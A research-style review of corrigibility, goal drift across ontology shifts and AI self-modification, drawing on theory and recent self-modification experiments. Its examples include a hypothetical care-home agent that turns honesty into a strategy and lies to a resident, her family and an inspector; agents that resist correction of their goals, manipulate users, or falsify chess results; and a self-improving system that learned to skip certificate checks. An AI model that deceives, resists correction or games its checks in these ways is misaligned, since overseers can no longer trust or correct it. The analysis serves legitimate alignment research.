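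Wentworth had come to doubt that corrigibility is a reflective concept at all. Yudkowsky approaches it by having an AI imagine that it is building another AI and might make mistakes, and ask how it would want that other AI to behave. This approach is very reflective, but the behaviour it leads to might have a plainer description. Wentworth looks for one in the way a planner divides up a problem. In an example from a related discussion, one part of a mind is drying a sweater for the evening and finds that its method would shrink the sweater. It could remove the conflict by deleting the goal of looking nice tonight. A planner whose parts did this would be useless, so the parts of any working planner must respect goals they didn't set, which looks a lot like corrigibility. A critic doubted that minds have such separate parts, and compared thinking to looking at one area of a large painting and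 then at another.

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that what people want is underdetermined and open to manipulation, and that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and brainwashing. An AI that changed its users' wishes until they never wanted to correct it would never resist a correction. On this view, corrigibility depends on human ideas about what a person really wants, even if it doesn't depend on the AI's internals.

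### Representing a value and holding it

One participant in the exchange thought that any efficient model of people must include their values as fairly explicit variables, because treating people as if they pursue goals makes it possible to predict them with little computation. Another objected that people often pursue things very different from the values they profess. The first replied that professed values also help with prediction, since people use them to model themselves. A teacher can better predict the mistakes in a maths test by knowing the correct answers. Similarly, a system can better predict people's clumsy attempts to pursue what they would want on reflection if it knows what that is.

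In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes warns that the concept of "human flourishing" may not extend to new situations as well for an AI as it seems to for people. The phrase is close to a synonym for "good", and people judge whether a strange new situation counts as flourishing by imagining it from several angles and noticing how they feel about it. The concept seems to extend well because they rely on these moral reactions. An AI that has learned the concept from examples has a bundle of associations, which may conflict when someone proposes, say, to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of the faith. A person would consult their moral reactions again, but the AI has none. A probe has the same limitation, because its labels record people's verdicts on old cases and not the reactions behind them.

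A good enough predictor of people could estimate their reactions instead. Someone suggested this to Byrnes, pointing out that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they got from somewhere. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are basically fine here, but expects later systems to work differently.

A perfect estimate of what people value would not by itself make an agent share those values. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines an observer who sees a man called Ahmed in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream, that queueing gets it for him, and that nobody minds. This doesn't make the observer want to join the queue, unless the observer already likes ice cream. Most people do feel some desire to fit in with others, or some sympathy if Ahmed looks sad, but Byrnes attributes this to human social instincts. An agent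 without those instincts could know exactly what people value and use that knowledge to manipulate them.

The participant who expected AIs to represent human values had conceded seeing no reason for an AI's own values to resemble them. Yudkowsky and Wentworth also agree on this. Yudkowsky separately worries that machine learning can't reliably direct an AI at a target even when the AI has a concept for it, and he guessed that this explained most of their disagreement. Wentworth doubted that, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either.

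A probe can establish that a network represents honesty, and a transfer experiment can establish that the next network does too, but neither shows that anything in the system uses honesty to choose its actions. A value may not have a single location to probe. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) argues that a human value is at present spread through the whole mind, rather than being a single concept or plan. A friendship, for example, can be lost while the concept of the friend and some of the feeling survive. Someone who meets an old friend may recognise them at once and feel a rush of warmth, but not be drawn back into the old habits of spending time together.

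### How honesty can turn into a strategy

An agent with several goals can revise one in light of the others, or replace them all with something simpler. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Theorists weigh simplicity against fit with the data, but an agent revising its values has no data to fit, so it weighs simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping its existing values and goals. Utilitarians, who care mainly about total welfare, strongly favor simplicity in this tradeoff.

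Ngo mentions a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. The same change might happen to an AI agent that helps run a care home and has learned to value both honesty and the residents' wellbeing.

1. The agent represents both concepts well. It can tell a lie from a mistake, and a contented resident from a miserable one.
2. It meets a conflict. A resident with dementia asks when her husband is coming, and he died years ago. Honesty favours one answer and her wellbeing another.
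3. It looks for a principle behind its earlier decisions. In 95 of the last 100, the honest answer was also the best one for the resident. In the other five it told the truth and did some harm.
4. It weighs simplicity against conservatism. Say that each separate value costs the agent c in complexity, and each earlier decision it has to disown costs d. Keeping both values costs 2c. Keeping only wellbeing costs c + 5d, which is less if c is greater than 5d.
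5. If so, honesty becomes a strategy. The agent still tells the truth on most days, because this usually serves the residents.
6. It acts on the new principle. It lies to the resident, then to her daughter, and eventually to an inspector whose report might upset the home.

An experimenter who tested the agent's honesty probe before and after the change might find no difference, because the agent has to recognise lies to tell them well. Ngo similarly argues, in discussing deception, that an AI's internal representation of good behaviour need not change much when the AI starts treating that behaviour as a means rather than an end.

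The table shows how much of this sequence simpler systems can go through.

| Step | Classifier | Reward model | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent honesty and wellbeing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weigh one against the other | No | Yes, as its training fixed it | Yes |
| Replace both with one principle | No | Perhaps, under further training | Yes |
| Act on the principle and face what follows | No | No | Yes |

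The third row is the most interesting for a testbed. Ngo thinks systematization could happen in two ways. The agent might reason its way to a new value, or training might push it there, since neural networks are biased towards simple solutions and sometimes generalise much better if training continues long after their error has stopped falling. Researchers could study the second way with a reward model. They might train it on answers where honesty and kindness almost always agree, keep training it with a penalty on large weights, and check at intervals which of the two it favours when they conflict. This would show how a learner compresses its labels, but little about what an agent would do if it noticed the conflict and thought about it.

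### Why would an agent change a goal it already has?

A commenter on Ngo's essay saw no reason for an agent that values X, Y and Z to rewrite itself to value W, even if W generates all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut, but it would keep checking W against X, Y and Z. This shortcut works like de Blanc's averaging rule, applied between a detailed and a coarse level of a single world model. Someone who likes Bob and Alice may come to work for the good of people in general in this way. Humans then tend to forget why they started and drift into caring about the general goal for itself, but an ideal agent would not.

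Ngo replied that the lower level doesn't stay as it was. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed with theology, that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. Darwin's theory summarised that idea but also showed that it had never quite made sense. Values can be vague in the same way. Someone who follows two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where they conflict, or even a settled view of what counts as lying. They can keep the rules but leave them undefined in many cases, or simplify the rules and change them in the process.

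The commenter's best example is a gear that someone wants to turn once a minute. Learning what the rest of the machine does gives that person no reason to want a different speed. That seems right, and it suggests that both sides are describing real goals. A precisely defined goal can stay the same as the agent learns more about everything around it. A goal stated in ordinary words leaves gaps, and an agent that has to act will fill them somehow, perhaps by drawing on its wider purposes, as Armstrong recommends for carbon-13. Reinterpreting a goal this way looks like help with an ontology shift when the goal is vague, but it is goal drift when the goal is precise.

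Ngo calls the idea speculative, and expects early general AI to be more conservative than people because artificial networks have more room to store complicated values than brains do. The opposite can also happen, with values becoming narrower. An AI that has learned to acquire resources and then trains only in environments where money is the sole resource may end up caring only about money.

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Seth Herd describes how an ordinary working agent might start to reinterpret its goals. After finishing a subtask, the agent asks what it was for, which is a useful habit in long projects. It traces the subtask to a larger task, and that task to a user's request. Usually the agent stops there. But it has been trained to clear up uncertainty about its goals, so it may go on to ask why it does what users ask. It might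 conclude that it wants to be helpful in the sense its makers intended. It might also conclude that being helpful means following any suggestion in its input, whether or not a human wrote it, or that preventing harm matters most and justifies forcing people to be safe.

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly tested this. The closest tested whether GPT-4-era models would move sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal it served. Researchers can run better tests on today's agents while those agents are still available. They can't use a classifier for these tests because it has no task to ask about.

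### Behaviour from imitation, behaviour from reward

Byrnes has a more general reason for distrusting language models as a testbed. During pretraining, a model that sees the letter "a" come next becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context, so observation turns directly into behaviour. Nothing like this happens in a brain, where predicting someone's next word and saying a word are different operations. Byrnes expects the most dangerous future systems to resemble brains in this respect. They would learn what to do through reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens whatever led to it, and would treat human behaviour as information about the world.

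In mid-2025, Byrnes made up figures for a hard mathematical proof to illustrate how much current models depend on imitation. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.001, and one with further reinforcement learning with probability 0.3. In this example, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises. Byrnes adds that if reinforcement learning came to contribute more, people should worry more about deception in language models as well.

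If Byrnes is right, the transfer results for probes are more likely to hold in agents than those for steering directions. In a language model, expecting honest text and writing honest text are the same thing, so a direction that raises one raises the other. In an agent whose world model is separate from its choices, steering with the same direction might only make the agent expect more honesty from other people. A probe only reads the concept, so it could work equally well in both.

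The goal would also be less settled. Byrnes's agent scores its plans with a learned value function, much as de Blanc's agent uses U, but the reward signal keeps changing that function while the agent works. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives the example of "it's bad to lie" turning into "it's bad to get caught lying". A reward that depends only on what people can observe doesn't distinguish the two rules. Both require an idea of what other people believe, so an experimenter might find the same concepts in an agent that avoids lying and one that avoids getting caught.

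Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose views Byrnes had summarised, replied that most alignment techniques, including interpretability and training on human feedback, should transfer between the two kinds of system. He also expects any new kind of agent to develop gradually and to use language models as components. A commenter on the 2026 essay suggested that a language model might keep human-like goals from its training on human text even as reinforcement learning makes it more capable. Byrnes answered that the influence of the original text would fade over a long enough period of independent discovery, because the system needs a way to select which new ideas to keep, and only success at reaching goals could do that reliably.

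*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts that language models are not secretly scheming, but takes this as evidence that they are not on the way to general intelligence, rather than that general intelligence will be safe. This is a stronger conclusion, since on that reading almost nothing learned from today's networks would carry over. But the argument is about what systems pursue. Byrnes's observer of the ice-cream queue understands Ahmed perfectly well, and the argument gives no reason to think that an agent driven by reward would lack the concept of a diamond or a lie.

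*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* points out that agents built around language models store their goals in plain language that people can read. This makes it easy to notice if the text changes, as when an agent edits its own stated values. But a reinterpretation like those Herd describes would change what the agent means by "helpful" without changing the text, so reading the text would not reveal it.

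### How human does a goal have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have rather alien motivations, but thinks this matters less than Yudkowsky supposes. Alien motivations would be disastrous in a system that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could, since slightly wrong values, pushed far enough, lead to a world that people would find worthless. Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build such a system. He thinks the aim should be an AI that follows instructions and rejects options such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown, even if it rejects them for odd reasons.

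Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers. They sort pictures in somewhat inhuman ways and can be fooled by carefully altered images that wouldn't fool a person, yet they are reliable enough for practical use. Carlsmith admits that knowing a concept doesn't imply being motivated by it. But networks learn what "honesty" means very early in training, which makes it more likely that their motivations will form around it. Natural selection couldn't shape human motivations around the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because people didn't have that concept until recently.

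The comparison with classifiers is less reassuring for a system that searches. Suppose a carried-over honesty probe badly overrates one answer in a thousand. A classifier that scores answers as they arrive makes a serious mistake on one in a thousand. An agent that generates many answers and picks the highest-scoring one will pick an overrated answer whenever it generates one. The chance of this is 0.8 per cent with eight candidates, 63 per cent with a thousand, and almost 100 per cent with ten thousand, even though the probe is as accurate as it was in the classifier.

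Researchers can measure how often a probe's score goes wrong by having the probe select among a language model's answers, without building an agent. Lee and Kondor had their carried probes choose among eight answers, and someone could repeat the test with eight thousand. But the test wouldn't show how dangerous a capable planner's top-scoring plan would be. Byrnes notes that language models under strong pressure to please a reward model often produce harmless gibberish, such as the word "bean" over and over, but expects a capable planner to find high-scoring plans that also work.

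Carlsmith's remedy is to give the AI rules about its own actions. An agent that refuses to lie checks whether this action is a lie, and won't tell one now even to prevent itself from telling five later. It therefore has less reason to search the whole space of outcomes for a flaw in its concept. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* pointed out a problem for value transfer. An AI that wants more people to live will build successors that want this too, but an AI that merely won't kill anyone itself has no such reason to pass on its reluctance, just as someone who can't bear to pick up insects may be happy to let somebody else do it. Byrnes suggested that a sense of responsibility might solve this, because a person who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. "I don't lie" has the same ambiguity as "easy for me", and a map between two networks doesn't determine who "I" refers to after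 the change.

Carlsmith concedes that alien motivations are harder to predict in unfamiliar situations, that an agent may find a harmful plan that its rules happen not to cover, and that relying on such motivations in systems smarter than people seems extremely dangerous. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* develops the first point. A language model's training text contains plenty of helpful assistants but no superintelligent ones, so if reinforcement learning made the model superintelligent, it would have to extrapolate how its friendly character would behave.

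### Game players as a middle case

Narrow agents at least choose actions, and many of them learn from reward. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would be more like MuZero than like a language model. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. Older game-playing programs also show how literally an agent can pursue its reward, as when one paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

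Chess programs are less useful for studying reinterpretation. A commenter on Ngo's essay remarked that chess has one objectively correct systematization, "win the game". A beginner who hates losing a queen learns to sacrifice it for checkmate, and nobody regrets the change. An agent that had to choose between honesty and kindness would have no final result to check its choice against. Chess programs also have few opportunities to misbehave. Someone else pointed out that no chess program has ever tried to shut down other software to get more computing power, but a program whose only actions are chess moves couldn't do so, whatever its goal.

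Researchers could build some of what is missing into a game. They could reward a player for two things that rarely conflict, change how the game presents its world, and see which reward the player gives up. They could also train one network to play and another only to predict what happens next in the same recorded games, then test probes from each network on the other. If Yudkowsky is right about actions, a probe for "wall" should transfer better than a probe for "place I can get to".

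Even a reflective concept has a small counterpart in chess. A program that plays against the clock has to decide which positions to spend more time on, and how hard a position is depends on both the program's search method and where the pieces stand. Two programs with different search methods would identify the same king as in check but might rate different positions as difficult. An experimenter could transfer both concepts from one program to the other and measure how much of each is lost. The right answers would be available for both, because the receiving program's own errors show which positions are hard for it.

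## Can anything stand in for an agent that deliberately modifies itself?

A game player chooses moves, but a self-improving agent also chooses what to become. When such a choice involves an ontology shift, it has four parts:

1. The world model changes, and the new one may lack concepts that the goal refers to.
2. The agent foresees the change and how it will affect later behaviour.
3. It compares possible successors and picks one by the goals it has now.
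4. The successor does the same, starting from the new world model and whatever goal it inherited.

Swapping one network for another supplies only the first part. In the experiment that transferred a truthfulness probe between Llama and Qwen, neither model predicted anything about the other or helped choose the map between them. Retraining has the same limitation, because the network doesn't choose how the training algorithm changes its weights. The experimenter decides which network comes next and what counts as a good translation, and then the experiment ends.

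A system that predicts the effects of changing itself and uses a goal to choose among the changes is already an agent, so researchers can't add these missing parts to a testbed and keep it non-agentic. Evidence about them has to come from theory or from experiments on agents.

### Three ways to value the future

Many arguments about AI risk assume that an agent will protect its goals, because a future self that shares them is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one kind of agent.

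In their model, the agent takes an action at each step and receives a percept. Its utility function u gives every history of actions and percepts a number between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each further step into the future by a factor γ. Each action consists of a move in the world and the utility function the agent will have at the next step, so the agent can rewrite its goal at any step. A parallel version lets it rewrite its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions.

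What it does with this power depends on how it values the future. Let h be the history after the next percept, π the policy the agent has now, and V the value of everything after that, worked out in the same way. The three kinds of agent then value an action as follows:

- hedonistic: E[u_next(h) + γV(h, π)]
- ignorant: E[u_now(h) + γV(h, π)]
- realistic: E[u_now(h) + γV(h, π_next)]

A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts as if it will always follow its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its modified self would do.

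Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The change takes effect after the current move. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, good play earns 0.6 per step on average, and an agent that doesn't try to win earns 0.1.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
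|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone because it still cares about chess when it makes the choice, and a future self with a different goal would play badly.

The proof for realistic agents follows the same reasoning. Suppose a successor would act worse after some percept, as judged by the original utility function. The agent assigns every percept a nonzero probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than making no change, and the agent won't choose it. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually encounters.

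Some common learning methods don't meet the conditions. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), model-free reinforcement learners don't evaluate future scenarios with their current utility function, and off-policy learners such as Q-learning don't predict how a modification will affect their later behaviour. A learned reward function may also reward changes to itself. The theorem therefore applies to a particular design, which a capable agent need not have.

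Keeping a goal is also not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist designers trying to correct a badly specified utility function. An agent meant to keep learning its designers' values might want to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

### Trusting a successor one cannot simulate

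A realistic agent has to predict its successors' behaviour, but a successor worth building will often be too clever for it to predict. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. A useful theory must explain such trust without assuming that the first agent can work out everything the second will do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an agent relying on formal proof must affirm in advance any judgement its successor might make, but Löb's theorem prevents it from affirming even its own reasoning in this way. If an agent instead trusts its future self without any reason, it can put off a task forever because it trusts that self to do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox. Demski and colleagues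 replace proof with probability and derive conditions under which an agent has no positive reason to modify itself. In their first theorem, however, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, which leaves nothing for a later self to work out. Another theorem requires the agent to assume that its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

### Does the ontology change in these models?

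Everitt and colleagues define utility on histories of actions and percepts, and no modification changes the agent's beliefs about how percepts follow from actions. De Blanc considered defining utility this way to avoid ontological crises, but rejected the idea. Their theorem therefore covers foresight, choice and repetition but not an ontology shift, which is the only one of the four present in the network experiments.

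Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, comes closer to joining the two. Hibbard's agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, q, and then computes utility from the model's internal states z:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The designers don't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they write the goal as specifications that the agent matches against the model. They might specify a person by name, physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard also proves that, under the usual assumptions, such agents will not choose to modify their utility functions.

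*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) develops this approach with a utility function for human values that changes as the agent's model becomes more accurate. But the designers build model updates into the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't choose them as actions. Although the framework includes both a changing ontology and self-modification, the agent never has to decide whether to adopt a new ontology based on how that would affect its goal.

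De Blanc's corridor shows why that decision is hard. Suppose the agent in the four-cell corridor expects a new sensor to reveal a fifth cell, and it can build its successor now. One candidate would stand at the right end and the other three steps from the left end, which are the same place in the old model. To choose between them, the agent has to score positions in a five-cell corridor before the sensor reveals it, and its utility function has no values for those positions. If it reads the goal as "the right end", the first candidate scores 1 and the second 0. If it reads the goal as "three steps from the left end", the scores are reversed. Under either reading, the agent would approve the successor that shares that reading, so a realistic agent would preserve whichever translation it started with.

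An agent that foresees the change has time to ask its designers which reading they intended. If it considers the two readings equally likely, either candidate has an expected value of 0.5. A third candidate that asked the designers first would be worth 0.9, if asking reduced the value by 0.1. A classifier cannot ask, so in this respect network experiments may make value transfer look harder than it would be for an uncertain agent. An agent that was sure of its reading would have no reason to ask.

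Demski treats the combination as unfinished work. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with a project that ran in spring 2025, Demski notes that an existing model of an AI serving several people assumes they all share one ontology. Demski adds that a treatment of ontological crises would have to explain where ontologies come from. One idea is to represent beliefs as a market that new stocks can enter. Demski calls these ideas "rather murky and speculative".

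### Goals that other agents can see

Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails if others can read the agent's goals and respond to them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that such an agent may have good reason to change its goals. The agent has to expect the change to bring better results by its old utility function, which will usually happen only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals.

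An agent may need to change its goal, not just its behavior, because others may respond to the goal itself. Suppose the agent promises Alice a reward for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, the agent gains nothing by giving her the reward, so she has no reason to believe the promise. If it visibly rewrites its utility function to penalize breaking a promise heavily, she can believe it. The rewrite serves the old goal, so even a realistic agent would go ahead.

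A series of such changes can end badly. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To add illustrative numbers to their story, suppose each would make 50 of its own product alone. If both adopt a goal that gives half weight to each product, they expect to make 70 of each, so the change looks better by both old goals. A third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 20 of each product, while surrender would yield 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, war is worth 20 and surrender is worth 100, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips, although each change was right by the goal it had at the time.

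Ontology shifts could cause the same kind of drift without any threats if each translation of the goal looked acceptable to the previous version of the agent but the first version would have rejected the result. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could design its new goal so that it refuses any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. That safeguard would work across ontology shifts only if later versions could still interpret the original goal. It also gives allies less reason to trust the agent, because the agent still defers to its old goal.

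The argument is weak for an agent with no rivals. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI that quickly became the most powerful being around would probably keep its utility function.

### Why an agent might decline to improve itself

An agent that can't be sure of passing on its goals might prefer not to build a successor at all. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that made it for much the same reasons it threatens people. Salib imagines a system that its designers rewarded for making paperclips and that came to value bending metal into the right shape. It uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The successor is an improvement by the measure of the reward, but a dangerous failure by the first system's own values.

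The first system can copy its reward function, but its real goal is spread across billions of parameters that it can't interpret. Even an exact copy of the goal might not help. If the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", a new system given that goal would compete with the first, because "I" would now refer to the new system. The phrase "easy for me" is ambiguous in the same way, but more is at stake here.

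Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning its successors. Salib expects recognising the danger to be the easiest and alignment the hardest. If so, an AI would see the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. If it could align its successors before it recognised any danger, it would never need to pause.

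On this argument, a reliable method of value transfer would remove an important reason for an agent not to improve itself. Success in the testbeds could make self-improvement both safer for the agent's goals and more likely, which would be good only if those goals were already acceptable.

The argument's weak point is that an agent's reluctance to improve itself may not stop more capable systems from being built. Salib acknowledges that people might build superintelligent systems without help from AI. Competition could also push AIs to improve themselves against their own preferences, though Salib thinks they could cooperate to prevent this more easily than people can. A frozen classifier can't test any of these claims because it can't refuse to be replaced.

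### Six models rewrite their own prompts

General models can refuse to modify themselves, and researchers have started to give them that choice. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models edit their own system prompts, the text a model reads before each conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that no further changes were needed. When it adopted a version, it wrote a handover note to its successor.

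In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in some it was asked to make a better version of itself, in whatever sense it chose. Each model had three runs of each kind, for a total of 54. These runs include much of what the network experiments leave out. The model tests a draft, which is a crude form of foresight, and selects its own successor, which carries on from there.

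Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, Opus usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended another GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model kept adding material such as frameworks for calming people in a crisis. Grok-4 tended to stop when it had no goal or was pursuing happiness, but not when it was trying to improve. In a network experiment, the researcher decides the number of changes. If each change carries some risk to a goal, an agent's willingness to stop is itself a safety property.

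Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred as stated values in all six models, and this core remained stable even in the run of 101 rounds, though its wording changed. Stroganov notes that the study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Part of the analysis also counted word stems wherever they appeared, so a search for "honest" would count "dishonest".

A more basic reason for caution is that the same trained network wrote every version in a run, so the values may have persisted because they were already in its weights. One of Stroganov's checks fits this explanation. A model compared answers written under the old and new prompts, without knowing which were which, and judged whether the new ones were better. It did this once while following the old prompt and once with no system prompt. For every model tested, the verdicts leaned the same way in both cases. The prompts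 the models wrote for themselves may therefore have had little influence on which successor they preferred.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing the underlying model mid-run. The values should survive the change if they are in the text, but if they are in the weights, the prompt should drift towards the new model's defaults. The same experiment would also combine a change of world model with a choice of successor.

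### Coding agents revise their values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied values that people had assigned to agents. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 worked on improving a program over 15 sessions, each starting from the code that the previous session had saved. An agent's instructions contained a short statement of one of four kinds of value, such as openness to change or conservation. One control group was given no statement of values, and another was given irrelevant text of similar length. There were six tasks and ten runs for each condition.

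In the main experiment, the software restored the value statement before every session, so the agents could improve their code but not change their values. The statements affected the results, which Liang and colleagues compared using Cliff's delta, the chance that a run from one group beats a run from another, minus the chance of the reverse. Over all the tasks, openness scored 0.38 against having no values, and conservation scored −0.27. The irrelevant text scored −0.06, which was not detectably different from having no values. On one programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run.

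When Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their own values, the differences in performance narrowed, because the best-performing values did worse than before and the worst-performing did better. This suggests that revision pulled the agents back towards habits they shared from training, since the best values should not have declined if the agents had simply kept whatever raised their scores. Chance may explain some of the narrowing, as extreme results tend to be less extreme the second time. Performance is also an indirect measure of values, because two agents with quite different values could write equally good programs.

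The two studies seem to disagree about whether values survive self-modification, but the values had different origins. Stroganov's models kept stating values they had chosen, while Liang and colleagues' agents could edit values someone else had written for them. A realistic agent whose utility function was the assigned statement would have had no reason to weaken it. Putting a value into an agent's instructions may therefore not give the agent that goal in the sense the theorem requires.

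### What counts as drift?

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to detect when repeated self-improvement changes a model's goals, and tests it on Qwen3-8B with 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. The system's Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning of the model's responses (weight 0.38), their statistical distribution (0.29), their structure (0.21) and their vocabulary (0.12). The average index stayed below the warning threshold of 0.44, while scores rose by 18.3 per cent in programming and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness.

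The index measures changes in responses, despite its name, so a model that learned to lay out its answers more clearly could score higher without any change of goal. The care-home agent that came to treat honesty as a strategy would score very low if it told the truth on most days and lied only to an inspector. Other results are hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within the allowed number of rounds, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

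Persistence can also mislead because what survives self-modification may not be a goal that anyone gave the system. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can edit both a working agent and the procedure for improving it. The researchers deliberately contaminated its tests with tasks in which secure websites had certificates that nobody had vouched for. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. Pu and colleagues also find that studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedures focus more on gains in ability than on whether constraints survive.

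### Self-modification without a new world model

These experiments show that researchers can study deliberate self-modification in existing general agents. So far the agents have mostly edited prompts, value statements, tools and code. Their main world model is in their weights, which did not change. GPT-4o had the same concept of honesty when it wrote its hundredth prompt as when it wrote its first, so its edits did not test whether that concept would survive a change in its world model.

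Some of the systems Pu and colleagues survey do change model parameters. A future experiment could let an agent choose among retrained versions of itself. The agent would predict how each candidate would interpret a goal, pick one, and hand the decision over to it. Researchers could compare the agent's predictions with the chosen candidate's behaviour and check the goal against labels, as they do with a transferred probe. Such an experiment would have all four parts, although the ontology shifts would probably be small.

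A direct test would need a general agent that modifies itself, which is what a prohibition would aim to prevent. Researchers can lose access to a model even without a ban. Stroganov, for example, had to leave Gemini-3 Pro out of the blind comparison of prompts because the model was no longer available. Under a ban, the closest substitute might be a small game-playing agent that chooses among successors with different world models, if the law allowed even that much self-modification.
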